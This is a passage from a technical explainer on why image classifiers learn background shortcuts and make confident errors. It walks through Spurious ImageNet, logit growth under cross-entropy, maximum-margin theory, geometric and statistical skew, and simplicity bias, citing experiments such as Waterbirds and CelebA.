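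All these figures are accuracies or counts of predicted labels, so they don't measure how confident the classifiers were when they were wrong. Researchers could measure that with the same images by recording the logits for each object on its different backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues partly defend networks' use of backgrounds, noting that people use context too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. In their image-by-image analysis, a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the original photographs correctly. The background misled it on only about 3%, meaning that it misclassified the original photograph but correctly classified the same object on a random background. Training on randomized backgrounds raised accuracy on mismatched images from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered it on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%.

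A background can thus carry real information and still be a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation's strength should not decide whether it is spurious, and that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The information in a background justifies giving it some weight, especially when the object is hard to see, but not letting it overrule a clearly visible object. The harm from relying on the background may also vary in degree. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which uses objects on plain black, plain white and random noise as controls, reports that recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between object and background grows. This fits a shortcut term that varies in size better than one that is either on or off.

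### Photographs with the shortcut but no object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) reversed the design. They collected unedited photographs that contain a class's shortcut but not its object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, and tested whether networks still predicted the class. They call a shortcut harmful if it can trigger that prediction by itself.

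To find such shortcuts, they used the fact that a network's last layer computes each logit as a sum of weighted internal features. For each class k, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to these weighted features over the class's training images. This lets them rewrite the logit as

f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one component to the logit for image x. For "hummingbird", one component tracked bird feeders. The decomposition resembles the core and shortcut terms of the running example, except that the researchers extracted it from a trained network, a ResNet50 hardened against small deliberate distortions of its input.

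A person then inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, looking at the training images that most activated each component and a synthetic image generated to maximize its activation. After a second person checked the choices, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained. The researchers built Spurious ImageNet for 100 of these shortcuts. They ranked nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection by the size of the shortcut component and kept 75 per class. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the shortcut and not the object, and at least two of four networks had to predict the class.

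The feeder was visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, far below the 95% match rate in Waterbirds. But the training set contains no images of hummingbird feeders without hummingbirds, so the ratio that sets the shortcut term in Bayes' theorem has no upper limit, and the data would support a very large term.

Spurious ImageNet uses only the order of the predicted probabilities. For each class, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen real example receives a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph of the shortcut alone. A network can therefore score a perfect 1 even if it is confidently wrong about every shortcut photograph, as long as it is more confident about the real examples. For "quill", where the shortcut is handwriting, one strong network scored 0.93 but still classified more than 70% of the handwriting photographs that contained no quill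 as quills.

The dataset includes only photographs that at least two networks had already misclassified, so these percentages are not natural error rates. In a small check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs of the shortcut for each of three classes without using a network to choose them. They recorded the probability that the hardened ResNet50 assigned to the absent object, then removed the shortcut components' positive contribution from the logit and measured the probability again.

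| Absent object | Shortcut shown | Predicted, out of 10 | Mean probability | Predicted after deletion | Mean probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 6 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | Buildings and canal | 8 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 |

These means cover all ten photographs, including those the network did not assign to the class, so they understate its confidence in the photographs it did misclassify as that class. A class that does not come first has a probability of at most 0.5. The three flag photographs that the network did not assign to the class therefore contributed at most 1.5 to the total of 7.0, so the other seven contributed at least 5.5, a mean of at least 0.79. The same reasoning gives a mean between 0.62 and 0.95 for the feeders and between 0.64 and 0.76 for the canals. The network gave these high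 probabilities to objects that weren't there, even though it classifies only 57.4% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. Many of the probabilities would still fall below a strict threshold such as 0.99.

Deleting the shortcut components is the more informative half of the check because it changes only the shortcut's part of the sum. The photograph is untouched, so pasted edges and strange textures cannot explain the result. The deletion removed most of the confidence, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 0.6 points. The evidence comes from 30 photographs and one network, but it directly links confidence in a wrong class to the size of a shortcut term.

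Neuhaus and colleagues also used an image generator to add shortcuts to existing photographs. Adding graffiti, for example, changed the prediction to "freight car" with high confidence, although no part of a freight car appeared. A shortcut can therefore be enough to produce a confident prediction without the object. However, the experiment is poor evidence of how confident networks normally are, because the generator steered each image towards a higher probability for the target class.

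Confident errors are easier on the shortcut photographs than on minority-group images, because the shortcut photographs contain no object that would be evidence against the shortcut. Often they also have no correct label, since "bird feeder" is not one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper's closest parallels to a waterbird in a forest are two photographs of bees on a feeder. All four networks classified both as "hummingbird", even though the bees are in plain view and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

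## How cross-entropy makes logits grow without limit

The shortcut term in the running example is about twice as large as the data warrant, and real networks overshoot in the same way because of the loss function. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) reports an average confidence close to 1 for a network trained with cross-entropy, which is possible only if the logits are very large.

The loss on an image, log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps falling as the log-odds m of the correct class grow, but never reaches zero. Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training image right. Doubling all of that classifier's weights doubles every m, so every loss falls. The weights can be doubled again and again with the same effect, so no finite set of weights minimizes the training loss.

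The running example needs one addition before the argument applies to it, because the bird and background terms alone would misclassify the minority images in the training set. Suppose that each of those training images gets a further +8 from details peculiar to it, which the network has memorized. Its log-odds are then −5 + 8 = 3. A new waterbird on land has no such term and stays at −5. Doubling every weight has these effects:

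| Image | Log-odds of the true class | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, in training | 7 to 14 | 0.999 to 0.999999 | 0.0009 to 0.0000008 |
| Waterbird on land, in training | 3 to 6 | 0.95 to 0.998 | 0.049 to 0.002 |
| Waterbird on land, new | −5 to −10 | 0.993 to 0.99995 (wrong) | 5.007 to 10.00005 |

No prediction changes. The loss falls on every training image and doubles on the new one, which plays no part in training.

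Without the memorized term, the scale of the logits would have a limit, because the 5% of training images with log-odds of −5 would be misclassified and their loss would rise as the weights grew. With the bird and background terms kept in the ratio 1 to 6, the average loss is lowest when both are about 0.48 times their size in the example. The background term is then 2.9, which is the log-odds for a 95% match rate, and the network misclassifies the waterbird on land with confidence 0.92. Once the network fits the misclassified training images, the loss no longer limits the scale.

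### The maximum-margin separator

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow. They considered a linear classifier with weight vector w, for which an example with features x and label y (+1 or −1) has log-odds m = y(w·x). For linearly separable data and a small fixed step size, they proved that after t steps of gradient descent

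w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The norm of the weights (the length of the vector w) therefore grows like log t, while their direction converges to the direction of ŵ. This vector is the maximum-margin separator:

ŵ = the shortest w for which y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

The distance from an example to the decision boundary is y(w·x) divided by the norm of w. The shortest vector that meets the condition, ŵ, therefore gives the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. That distance, called the geometric margin, is 1 divided by the norm of ŵ. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, maximize this margin explicitly. Gradient descent ends up at the same boundary even though the loss has no margin term. Soudry and colleagues prove a matching result for more than two classes.

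An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly like exp(−m) as its margin m grows. The training waterbird on land, with a margin of 3, therefore contributes about 50 times as much as the one on water, whose margin is 7. After the doubling, the margins are 6 and 14, and the waterbird on land contributes about 3,000 times as much. As the weights grow, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and the direction of the weights settles where those examples are farthest from the boundary.

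Growth like log t is very slow because doubling log t means squaring t. If the network in the example reached −5 after 1,000 steps, it would need about a million steps to reach −10 and a trillion to reach −20. The direction also converges slowly. Its error shrinks like 1/log t, whereas the training loss falls like 1/t. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) traced the slowness to the vanishing gradient. When they increased the step size in inverse proportion to the gradient, the margin converged much faster.

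### Deep networks and Adam

Part of the result still holds for image networks, although they are not linear in their weights. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power L. Many standard networks have this property once their bias terms (added constants) are removed, with L equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies the logits by eight.

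Lyu and Li assume that training has reached a loss low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. From then on, the norm of the weights grows like (log T)^(1/L), where L is the network's depth and T is the sum of the step sizes so far. The logits grow like the norm to the power L, which is log T, so depth doesn't change their growth rate. The result about direction is weaker than in the linear case, because the weights tend towards a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but another direction may have a larger margin. The proof also leaves out bias terms, which ordinary image networks have, although in an experiment on handwritten digits the margin also kept rising when the network had bias terms.

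In another run on the digits, Lyu and Li raised the step size as the loss fell. After 9,000 epochs (passes through the training set), the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which requires log-odds of at least 1,840 on every training image. The logarithmic pace therefore comes from using a fixed step size, and log-odds can grow faster when the step size increases.

Many practitioners train with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each weight. In simulations by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and random mini-batches did not change the limiting direction, but Adam did. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends towards the maximum margin measured relative to the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The proof omits the small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that Adam uses to avoid division by zero.

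Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, restore the small constant in Adam's denominator and find two phases. At first, the weights grow roughly in proportion to the summed step sizes, and the classifier nearly maximizes the margin relative to the largest weight. Once the gradient has shrunk to about the size of the constant, the weights grow logarithmically, and their direction drifts extremely slowly towards the Euclidean maximum margin. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, this second phase begins when the smallest log-odds in the training set are roughly 18, far higher than a confident error requires. Both analyses use the whole training set at every step. With one example per step, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that the direction depends on the data and can be the Euclidean one. Adam therefore makes the direction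 harder to predict, but the weights still grow without limit, and at first they grow faster.

### What limits the growth in practice

With weight decay, the training loss reaches its minimum at a finite weight norm, because the penalty grows with the square of the norm while the gain from scaling the weights further shrinks exponentially. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that weight decay can improve calibration appreciably with minimal effect on test error, as we would expect if it acts mainly on the scale of the logits.

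Stopping early has a similar effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights after t steps of size η with the weights that minimize the loss under a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, starting from zero, the ratio of the two norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so for them the formula is only a rough guide. Jones and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 for their standard networks, which at a step size of 0.001 corresponds to stopping after ten million steps. For group DRO on Waterbirds they used a weight decay of 1, which at the same step size corresponds to stopping after 1,000 steps.

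Wu and colleagues also show that early stopping can improve calibration when the labels are noisy and the classifier has enough parameters to fit all of them. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of training examples grows. Running it to convergence makes the expected loss on new data infinite, and the calibration error never falls below a fixed positive level. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that early stopping also produces calibrated probabilities in shallow neural networks.

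These guarantees offer little protection to a minority group. Wu and colleagues choose the stopping time using the true parameters, which nobody knows in practice. They also average the calibration error over the whole population, so a group that makes up 1.2% of the population can add at most 0.012 to the error, even if the classifier is certain and wrong about every image in the group.

Practitioners also don't usually stop training at the point of best calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that calibration and the ability to tell the classes apart were best at different epochs. On the same dataset, *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) found that choosing the epoch with the best calibration significantly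 raised the test error. Someone who selects for accuracy will therefore tend to keep training while the logits grow. Sagawa and colleagues trained their Waterbirds and CelebA networks until they fitted nearly every training image, and at that stage scaling up the logits lowers the loss.

If nothing else stops the logits from growing, the limits of computer arithmetic eventually will. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks, mostly on modular arithmetic, without weight decay. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradients aligned strongly with the direction that scales up the logits without changing the predictions. Eventually the exponential of the true class's logit was so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounded away the other classes' terms in the softmax sum, and the computed loss became exactly zero.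 With two classes this happens at log-odds of about 16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999999, so the limit does not prevent confident errors. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) points out that higher precision only postpones the numerical problem.

### Confidence in errors during training

If this account is right, a network should become more confident in its errors as training continues, even as it makes fewer of them. Soudry and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation image, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t, where t is the number of gradient descent steps. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay for far longer than usual.

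| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. If nearly all the validation loss came from errors, the average loss per error rose from about 4 to about 13. The norm of the last layer doubled when the number of epochs increased 80-fold, much sooner than if doubling the norm required squaring the number of steps, as the theorem implies. The theorem is about the late stages of training a linear classifier, so it describes the shape of the growth better than its timing.

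Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and measured the test loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the average test loss rose markedly. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The softmax probabilities on misclassified test images also became more concentrated throughout training, so the network grew steadily more confident in its errors.

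Part of this could be a selection effect. As training corrects the easier errors, the average loss on the remaining ones would rise even if their logits stayed the same. But the average loss over the whole test set also rose, and since that set is fixed, the loss on some images must have grown. A simple law of growth doesn't easily explain the timing, because a smaller learning rate should slow the growth. The smaller steps probably let the network fit the training images it was still getting wrong, so those images no longer limited the scale of the logits.

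CIFAR-10 has no labelled shortcut, so these experiments show that confidence in errors grows in general but can't show it for minority-group errors specifically. The growth seems to extend to all kinds of input, because *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that the norm of the logits rises during training even on images from outside the training distribution.

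### Scale and direction

The same paper factors the logit vector into a magnitude and a direction, and the direction alone determines the predicted class. Similarly, the direction of a linear classifier's weights determines which images it misclassifies, while their norm sets the scale of the log-odds.

The growing scale of the logits explains why the network in the running example gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.99995 instead of 0.92, but it would do the same for any other error, such as a misclassified blurred landbird on land. The network misclassifies waterbirds in forests because of the direction of its weights, which depends on whatever leads margin maximization to favor the background over the bird.

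The scale of the logits also can't explain why accuracy on blond men in CelebA fell as Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold. Multiplying all the log-odds by the same positive number leaves the images in the same order of confidence. At any given coverage, the classifier would therefore classify the same images and make the same mistakes, whether its typical probability was 0.7 or 0.9999.

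## Why maximizing the margin favors the shortcut

Gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin separator. In the simplest version of the problem, that separator gives no weight to the background, though we might expect it to rely more on the background than on the bird. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from this puzzle.

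Suppose the core feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut is also +1 or −1 but matches the label in only a fraction p of the training images. All the images then fall on four points, the corners of a square. With a core weight w_c and a shortcut weight w_s, the log-odds of the true class are w_c + w_s when the shortcut matches the label and w_c − w_s when it does not. The maximum-margin separator is the pair of weights with the smallest norm that makes both at least 1, which is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The match rate has no effect because it changes only how many images lie at each corner. A new waterbird on land would get the same log-odds as a waterbird on water.

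Classifiers fitted to slightly more realistic data don't behave this way. Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into the digits 0–4 and 5–9, and turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough to make the two classes linearly separable. They added one more number to each image, +100 or −100, to represent a background color. At test time, this number always indicated the wrong class. The maximum-margin separator's test accuracy fell steadily as the share of training images whose number indicated the correct class rose from 50% to 100%. They found similar results with two classes of CIFAR-10.

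The researchers wanted an explanation that holds even for easy tasks, so they imposed five constraints, each ruling out a simpler reason for failure.

| Constraint | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| The core features determine the label | If they were noisy, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut for extra information |
| The core features have the same distribution in training and testing | The test objects could simply be harder, for instance partly hidden |
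| Within a class, the shortcut is independent of the core features | The classifier could exploit a relation between the two that later breaks |
| The shortcut takes only two values in training | Many weak shortcuts could add up to one that fits every training image |
| The core features and the shortcut are separate inputs | The classifier might be unable to use the object without picking up the background |

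The MNIST task and the four points both meet all five conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues found that two causes of failure, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew, remain even under these conditions.

### Geometric skew

Real images vary more than the four points do. Some birds are hard to recognize and lie close to the boundary, and a larger training set contains more of them. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin separators to the core features alone, the norm of the weights grew with the number of training images. They do not prove that the norm must grow, but they suspect that it grows because of rare, hard examples.

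Because of this growth, a classifier that ignores the shortcut needs a large norm to fit every training image by its core features. A classifier that fits the majority images largely through the shortcut needs a much smaller norm, because it only has to tailor its core weights to the few minority images. The maximum-margin separator is the solution with the smallest norm, so it uses the shortcut.

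Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority images by core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all images that way. For a shortcut of ±1, and leaving out a term that is small when fitting all the images is costly, the theorem gives

1 − 2r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

As the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on the shortcut weight approaches 1. When the shortcut matches the label only half the time, r is close to 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards 0. The paper's informal statement uses the square root of r in the lower bound, but the proof supports a stronger bound that uses r itself.

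Switching the background from matching to mismatched lowers the log-odds by 2w_s. If the shortcut weight w_s is near 1, a majority image at the minimum log-odds of 1 would drop to about −1, so the classifier would be about as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one.

An invented example shows how this depends on the skew. Suppose the hardest minority image in training has a core value of 2, and the hardest majority image, from a much larger sample, has a core value of 0.5 or 0.1. The last two columns describe a new minority image as hard as the hardest majority image. The first of these columns is for the maximum-margin separator itself, and the second is for the separator after training has scaled up the weights until the nearest training images have log-odds of 7.

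| Core value of hardest majority image | Norm with core feature alone | Norm with both features | Core and shortcut weights | Log-odds of new minority image | Log-odds after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.80, 0.60 | −0.2 | −1.4 (wrong, confidence 0.80) |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.95, 0.90 | −0.8 | −5.7 (wrong, confidence 0.997) |

A stronger skew therefore makes errors more confident as well as more common. But the theorem bounds only the shortcut weight, and a positive weight doesn't guarantee an error. In the first row, the classifier correctly labels every new minority image with a core value above 0.75.

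For neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues measured the distance the weights travel from their starting point instead of the norm. This distance also grew with the size of the training set, although on CIFAR-10 it levelled off when they used Adam with a shrinking learning rate. They also drew colored lines on CIFAR-10 images so that the color matched the class in half of the training images. A ResNet lost at least ten points of accuracy when the correlation no longer held.

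In another test, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs. All but about 20 of the 18,000 training images were bluish, and the rest were greenish. Although the tint was unrelated to the label, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points on greenish test images. The researchers attribute the drop to a hidden shortcut, the difference between the blue and green channels. Subtracting green from blue leaves a normal copy of a bluish picture but a negative of a greenish one, so a classifier that uses the difference gets reversed evidence from greenish images. Accuracy fell in both tests, but the researchers did not measure the networks' confidence.

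### Statistical skew

The four points have no geometric skew, and their maximum-margin separator does not use the shortcut. But gradient descent reaches that separator only in the limit of infinite training, and real training stops long before then.

At the start of training, every image has the same loss, so each contributes equally to the weight updates. Every image increases the core weight. The fraction p whose shortcut matches the label also increase the shortcut weight, while the rest decrease it, for a net effect of 2p − 1, or 0.9 at a match rate of 95%. The shortcut weight therefore grows almost as fast as the core weight. Later in training, the mismatched images do little to correct this because the classifier already fits them and their gradients are small.

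For cross-entropy and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues derive equations for the log-odds m after a total training time t (the sum of the step sizes):

m + exp(m) = 1 + 2pt for matching images,

m + exp(m) = 1 + 2(1 − p)t for mismatched images.

Solving these for a match rate of 95% gives the following values.

| Time t | Log-odds, matching | Log-odds, mismatched | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight / core weight |
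|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 0.44 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 5.22 | 2.18 | 3.70 | 1.52 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 9.85 | 6.90 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.46 | 11.51 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The shortcut weight settles at half of log 19, or 1.47, and loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing. The general theorem uses the closely related exponential loss and covers any task that meets the five constraints and has no geometric skew. In that setting, the ratio of the shortcut term to the core term shrinks like 1/log t, and more slowly when the match rate is higher.

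The log-odds of a mismatched image are always positive after the start, so statistical skew alone never causes an error on the four points. It only makes the classifier less confident in its correct answers on the minority group, with a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.995 at t = 100. The classifier could still misclassify a new minority image with much weaker core evidence than the training images. But even with no core evidence, a shortcut term of about 1.5 would produce a confidence of only 0.82. At a match rate of 95%, statistical skew can therefore explain low-confidence errors on hard images, but not errors made with 0.99 confidence.

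To test for the effect in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset in which each digit appeared once with each value of the shortcut. They duplicated the copies whose shortcut matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin separator unchanged, so any extra reliance on the shortcut must come from statistical skew. When the shortcut changed at test time, a network trained on the duplicated data lost more accuracy than one trained on the control data. The same happened with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but even the ResNet trained on the control data was not fully robust. The researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

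### When the shortcut outweighs the core feature

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the geometric argument for not comparing the shortcut weight with the core weight. It gives an example of a linear classifier that puts some weight on the shortcut and still classifies every test image correctly. To explain accuracy below 50% on a minority group, a theory has to show that the shortcut term is larger than the core term.

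They study what they call a linear perception task, in which each example has three parts:

- a core feature equal to the label, +1 or −1;
- a shortcut of size B, with B greater than 1, whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples;
- d − 2 inputs of random noise, drawn separately for each example from a standard normal distribution.

The main experiment used B = 10, d = 300, and 1,000 training examples. The classifier therefore had fewer weights than training examples, whereas many explanations of shortcut reliance assume it has more (overparameterization). After 50,000 epochs of standard training, it fitted every training example, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On new data, its accuracy was about 90% on the majority group and 30% on the minority group. Using the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on both groups.

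Maximizing the margin favors the shortcut because the shortcut is larger than the core feature. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much to the log-odds as a weight of 1 on the core feature. A classifier that relies on the shortcut must also use noise to fit the minority examples, which the shortcut alone would misclassify, but this adds little to the weight norm when there are many noise inputs and few minority examples.

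The theorem states when this combination wins. Let k be the number of minority examples among n training examples. If k is less than n/10, d is at least C₁ k log(3n), B exceeds C₂√(d/k), and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin separator satisfies

B w_s > w_c.

The proof compares the best classifier that favors the shortcut with the best classifier that favors the core feature, where both can use the noise. It shows that the one that favors the shortcut has the smaller norm.

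The theorem's constants limit the cases it covers. C₂ is about 0.7, which is not restrictive, but C₁ is several million in the proof, so the experiment, with 300 inputs and about 100 minority examples, is far outside the range the theorem guarantees. A corollary extends the result to classifiers with fewer weights than examples, but with these constants it requires the minority group to make up less than about one in 100 million examples. Constants in such proofs are often very loose, and the experiment suggests that these are too, but for realistic group sizes the evidence comes only from the experiment.

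A new minority example has log-odds

m = w_c − B w_s + noise,

where the noise term follows a normal distribution with mean zero. By the theorem, the center of this distribution, w_c − B w_s, is negative, so the classifier is wrong on more than half of new minority examples. Working backwards from the accuracies of 90% and 30%, the shortcut term in the experiment was about 2.4 times the core term.

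Puli and colleagues analyze only accuracy, but combining their result with earlier ones implies two things about confidence. First, signed confidence on the minority group is normally distributed with a negative mean, so by Jones and colleagues' proposition, accuracy falls as the confidence threshold rises. The linear task thus reproduces the pattern seen on blond men in CelebA, which the scale of the logits could not explain. Second, as the weights keep growing, the classifier's confidence in each of its errors on new minority examples approaches 1.

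Neither consequence establishes how confident the errors are at a realistic stopping time. The theorem proves only the sign of w_c − B w_s, and if the center were only slightly below zero, the classifier would make many errors with low confidence. The closest available measurement is the loss, which depends on confidence. In the experiment, the minority group's loss approached zero on the training data but was higher than the majority group's on new data.

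### Uniform margins

Maximizing the margin sets a lower bound on the log-odds of every training example but no upper bound. It therefore allows a classifier like the one in the running example, which gives log-odds of 7 to the waterbird on water and 3 to the memorized waterbird on land.

Puli and colleagues propose aiming instead for a uniform margin, where every training example has the same log-odds b. They prove that in the linear perception task, if there are more examples than weights, the only classifier with a uniform margin puts a weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else. Two examples with the same label have the same core value, so if only one of them matches the shortcut, any weight on the shortcut makes their log-odds differ. The noise would have to cancel this difference exactly on every example, which has probability zero with that many examples. The classifier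 also gives new minority examples log-odds of exactly b, so it classifies them correctly and with the same confidence as majority examples.

The guarantee doesn't hold when a network has more weights than training examples, as most image networks do. Many classifiers then have uniform margins, including some that use the shortcut and equalize their margins by memorizing training examples. Puli and colleagues still report that loss functions favoring uniform margins improve worst-group accuracy.

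Limiting the size of the weights need not make margins uniform. In the linear task with 800 inputs, a very small penalty on the squared weights raised accuracy on test data with a reversed correlation to about 50%, but stronger penalties lowered it below the accuracy with no penalty. When the weights must stay small, the classifier favors the shortcut because a small weight on it has a large effect. Weight decay can therefore keep the logits small while making them depend proportionally more on the shortcut.

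On CelebA, the settings had the opposite effect. Puli and colleagues compare two runs of standard training, and the one with the larger learning rate and weight decay had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, about 20 points higher than the other. The best network in that run had a loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and minority groups. A single image with that loss has log-odds of 0.7, so this network was probably much less confident overall. The researchers think large steps made training too unstable for the margins to grow. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links robustness to large learning rates, through an analysis in which correctly classified majority images contribute a vanishing part of the gradient.

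### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The linear results apply most directly to a network's last layer, which is linear. But the features it receives change during training, and they may not keep bird and background as separate as the five constraints require. Lyu and Li's result for deep networks also doesn't guarantee the largest margin.

Experiments suggest that the preference also holds in nonlinear networks. Puli and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 3,000 examples of their task. After 40,000 epochs, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the correlation between shortcut and label was reversed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that nonlinear models rely on shortcuts more than linear ones do, and that deeper models rely on them more than shallower ones. The linear theory may therefore understate the problem.

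*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network trained on cross-entropy with fresh examples at every step, so that it can't memorize. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether two of the inputs differ. No linear classifier can compute this, whereas the shortcut is a single input. The paper proves that the network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast. Its log-odds on the majority group are soon so large that the gradient nearly vanishes, and the network learns little of the core feature. By the end of the training period that the proof covers, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority group and close to zero on the minority group.

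This proof also covers errors but not confidence. But if the output depends almost entirely on the shortcut, reversing the shortcut should roughly reverse the log-odds, and the network would be about as confident on minority images as on majority ones. The theorem also requires the minority group's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too and retains the shortcut.

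*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes the start of training for a network that behaves almost like a linear model around its initial weights. Such a network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut's strength, discounted for how often it fails, exceeds the core feature's strength. Strength plays the same role as B in the linear perception task. Both analyses assume its value, so neither explains why a network would respond more strongly to a forest than to the bird in front of it.

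## Simplicity bias

One common answer is that the forest is a simpler feature than the bird. Green texture almost anywhere in the picture is enough to identify a forest, while telling a waterbird from a landbird takes details such as the bill and the feet. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, and many researchers have seen it as a benefit because it helps explain why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it also produces shortcuts. To test this, they needed a measure of simplicity that doesn't refer to what networks prefer, because otherwise "networks prefer simple features" would be true by definition.

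### Simplicity as a number of linear pieces

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If a feature is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, one cut at zero separates the classes. In what they call a slab feature, the classes alternate in bands along the number line, so k bands need k − 1 cuts. All these features can determine the label perfectly, so they are equally informative even though some are simpler than others.

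Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a dataset with one linear feature and one three-band slab feature. The linear input equals the label, +1 or −1. The slab input is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal chance, for positive ones. The other inputs are random noise. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent adjusts only that layer's incoming weights. After a small, fixed number of steps, the network classifies almost all new examples correctly, using essentially only the linear input. Its weights on that input exceed those on the slab by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

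The network relies on the linear input instead of the slab because, early in training, every example pushes a hidden unit's weight on the linear input in the same direction. Positive examples with a slab value of +1 and those with −1 push the slab weight in opposite directions, so the pushes nearly cancel and the slab weights stay close to their starting values. By the time the slab weights could matter, the network already classifies the examples using the linear input.

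The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's score passes 1, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the logits become. LaBonte and Muthukumar's 2026 proof covers cross-entropy for a similar pair of features.

### Swapping one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues took a trained network and replaced one feature in each test example with the same feature from another, randomly chosen example. The swap changes the logits if they depend on that feature and otherwise leaves them as they were. They measured the effect by AUC, which is 1 if the logits rank all examples of one class above all examples of the other, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

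Two datasets were synthetic, with 50 inputs each. Each image in the third, MNIST-CIFAR, had a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck.

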